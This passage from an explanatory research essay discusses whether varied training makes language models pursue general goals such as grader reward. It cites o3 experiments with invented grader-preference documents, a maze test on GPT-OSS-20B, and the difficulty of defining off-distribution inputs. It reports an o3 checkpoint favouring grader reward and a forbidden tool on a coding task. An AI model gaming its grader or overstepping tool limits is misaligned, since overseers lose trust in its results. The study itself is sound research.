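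The same argument applies to planning, which is also slow to learn and useful nearly everywhere. A policy with varied training is therefore more likely to have a general strategy that it will follow in new situations, where a goal may predict its behaviour better than a list of its habits. But varied training doesn't determine which goal that will be. Doing what the grader rewards and doing what the developers want can both work in every environment, and they earn the same reward wherever the grader is accurate.

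The o3 results fit the hypothesis but don't really test it, because the late checkpoint had more training than the early one, whereas the hypothesis is about more varied training. A proper test would train two copies of a model for equally long, one on a few kinds of task and one on many, and then give both the contrasting documents. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general tool for such questions, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

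### What is still new to a language model

"Off-distribution" has a less clear meaning for a language model than it had for CoinRun, where the researchers had generated every training level. A language model learns from a large share of everything people have written, and then from reinforcement learning on tasks that its developers seldom publish. Few outsiders could say whether its training included a given situation, let alone how often.

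Almost every input is new if only exact matches with the training data count as familiar. If each of the inner 13 by 13 squares of a grid can be open or a wall, there are 2¹⁶⁹ possible grids, or about 7 × 10⁵⁰, so most of the large grids in the experiment were almost certainly absent from GPT-OSS-20B's training data. But that data surely included text about mazes, keys and doors. The useless key was unusual mostly because such keys are rare, since a key in a game or a story usually opens something.

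A tester can respond by using facts that can't have been in the training data. The invented documents supplied such facts. Before the experiment, o3 could not have read that its grader preferred single quotation marks in one world and double in another, so it is very unlikely to have a stored response to that particular fact. It may still have stored responses based on general rules about pleasing graders, since people have written a good deal about those.

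The scope of a result also becomes harder to define. A model might act on what seems to satisfy users in ordinary chat and think about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified distribution of inputs, and limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The late o3 checkpoint's 87% and 9% come from a coding task with a supervisor and a forbidden tool. Testing how it would treat a promise in a conversation about holiday plans would require a separate experiment.
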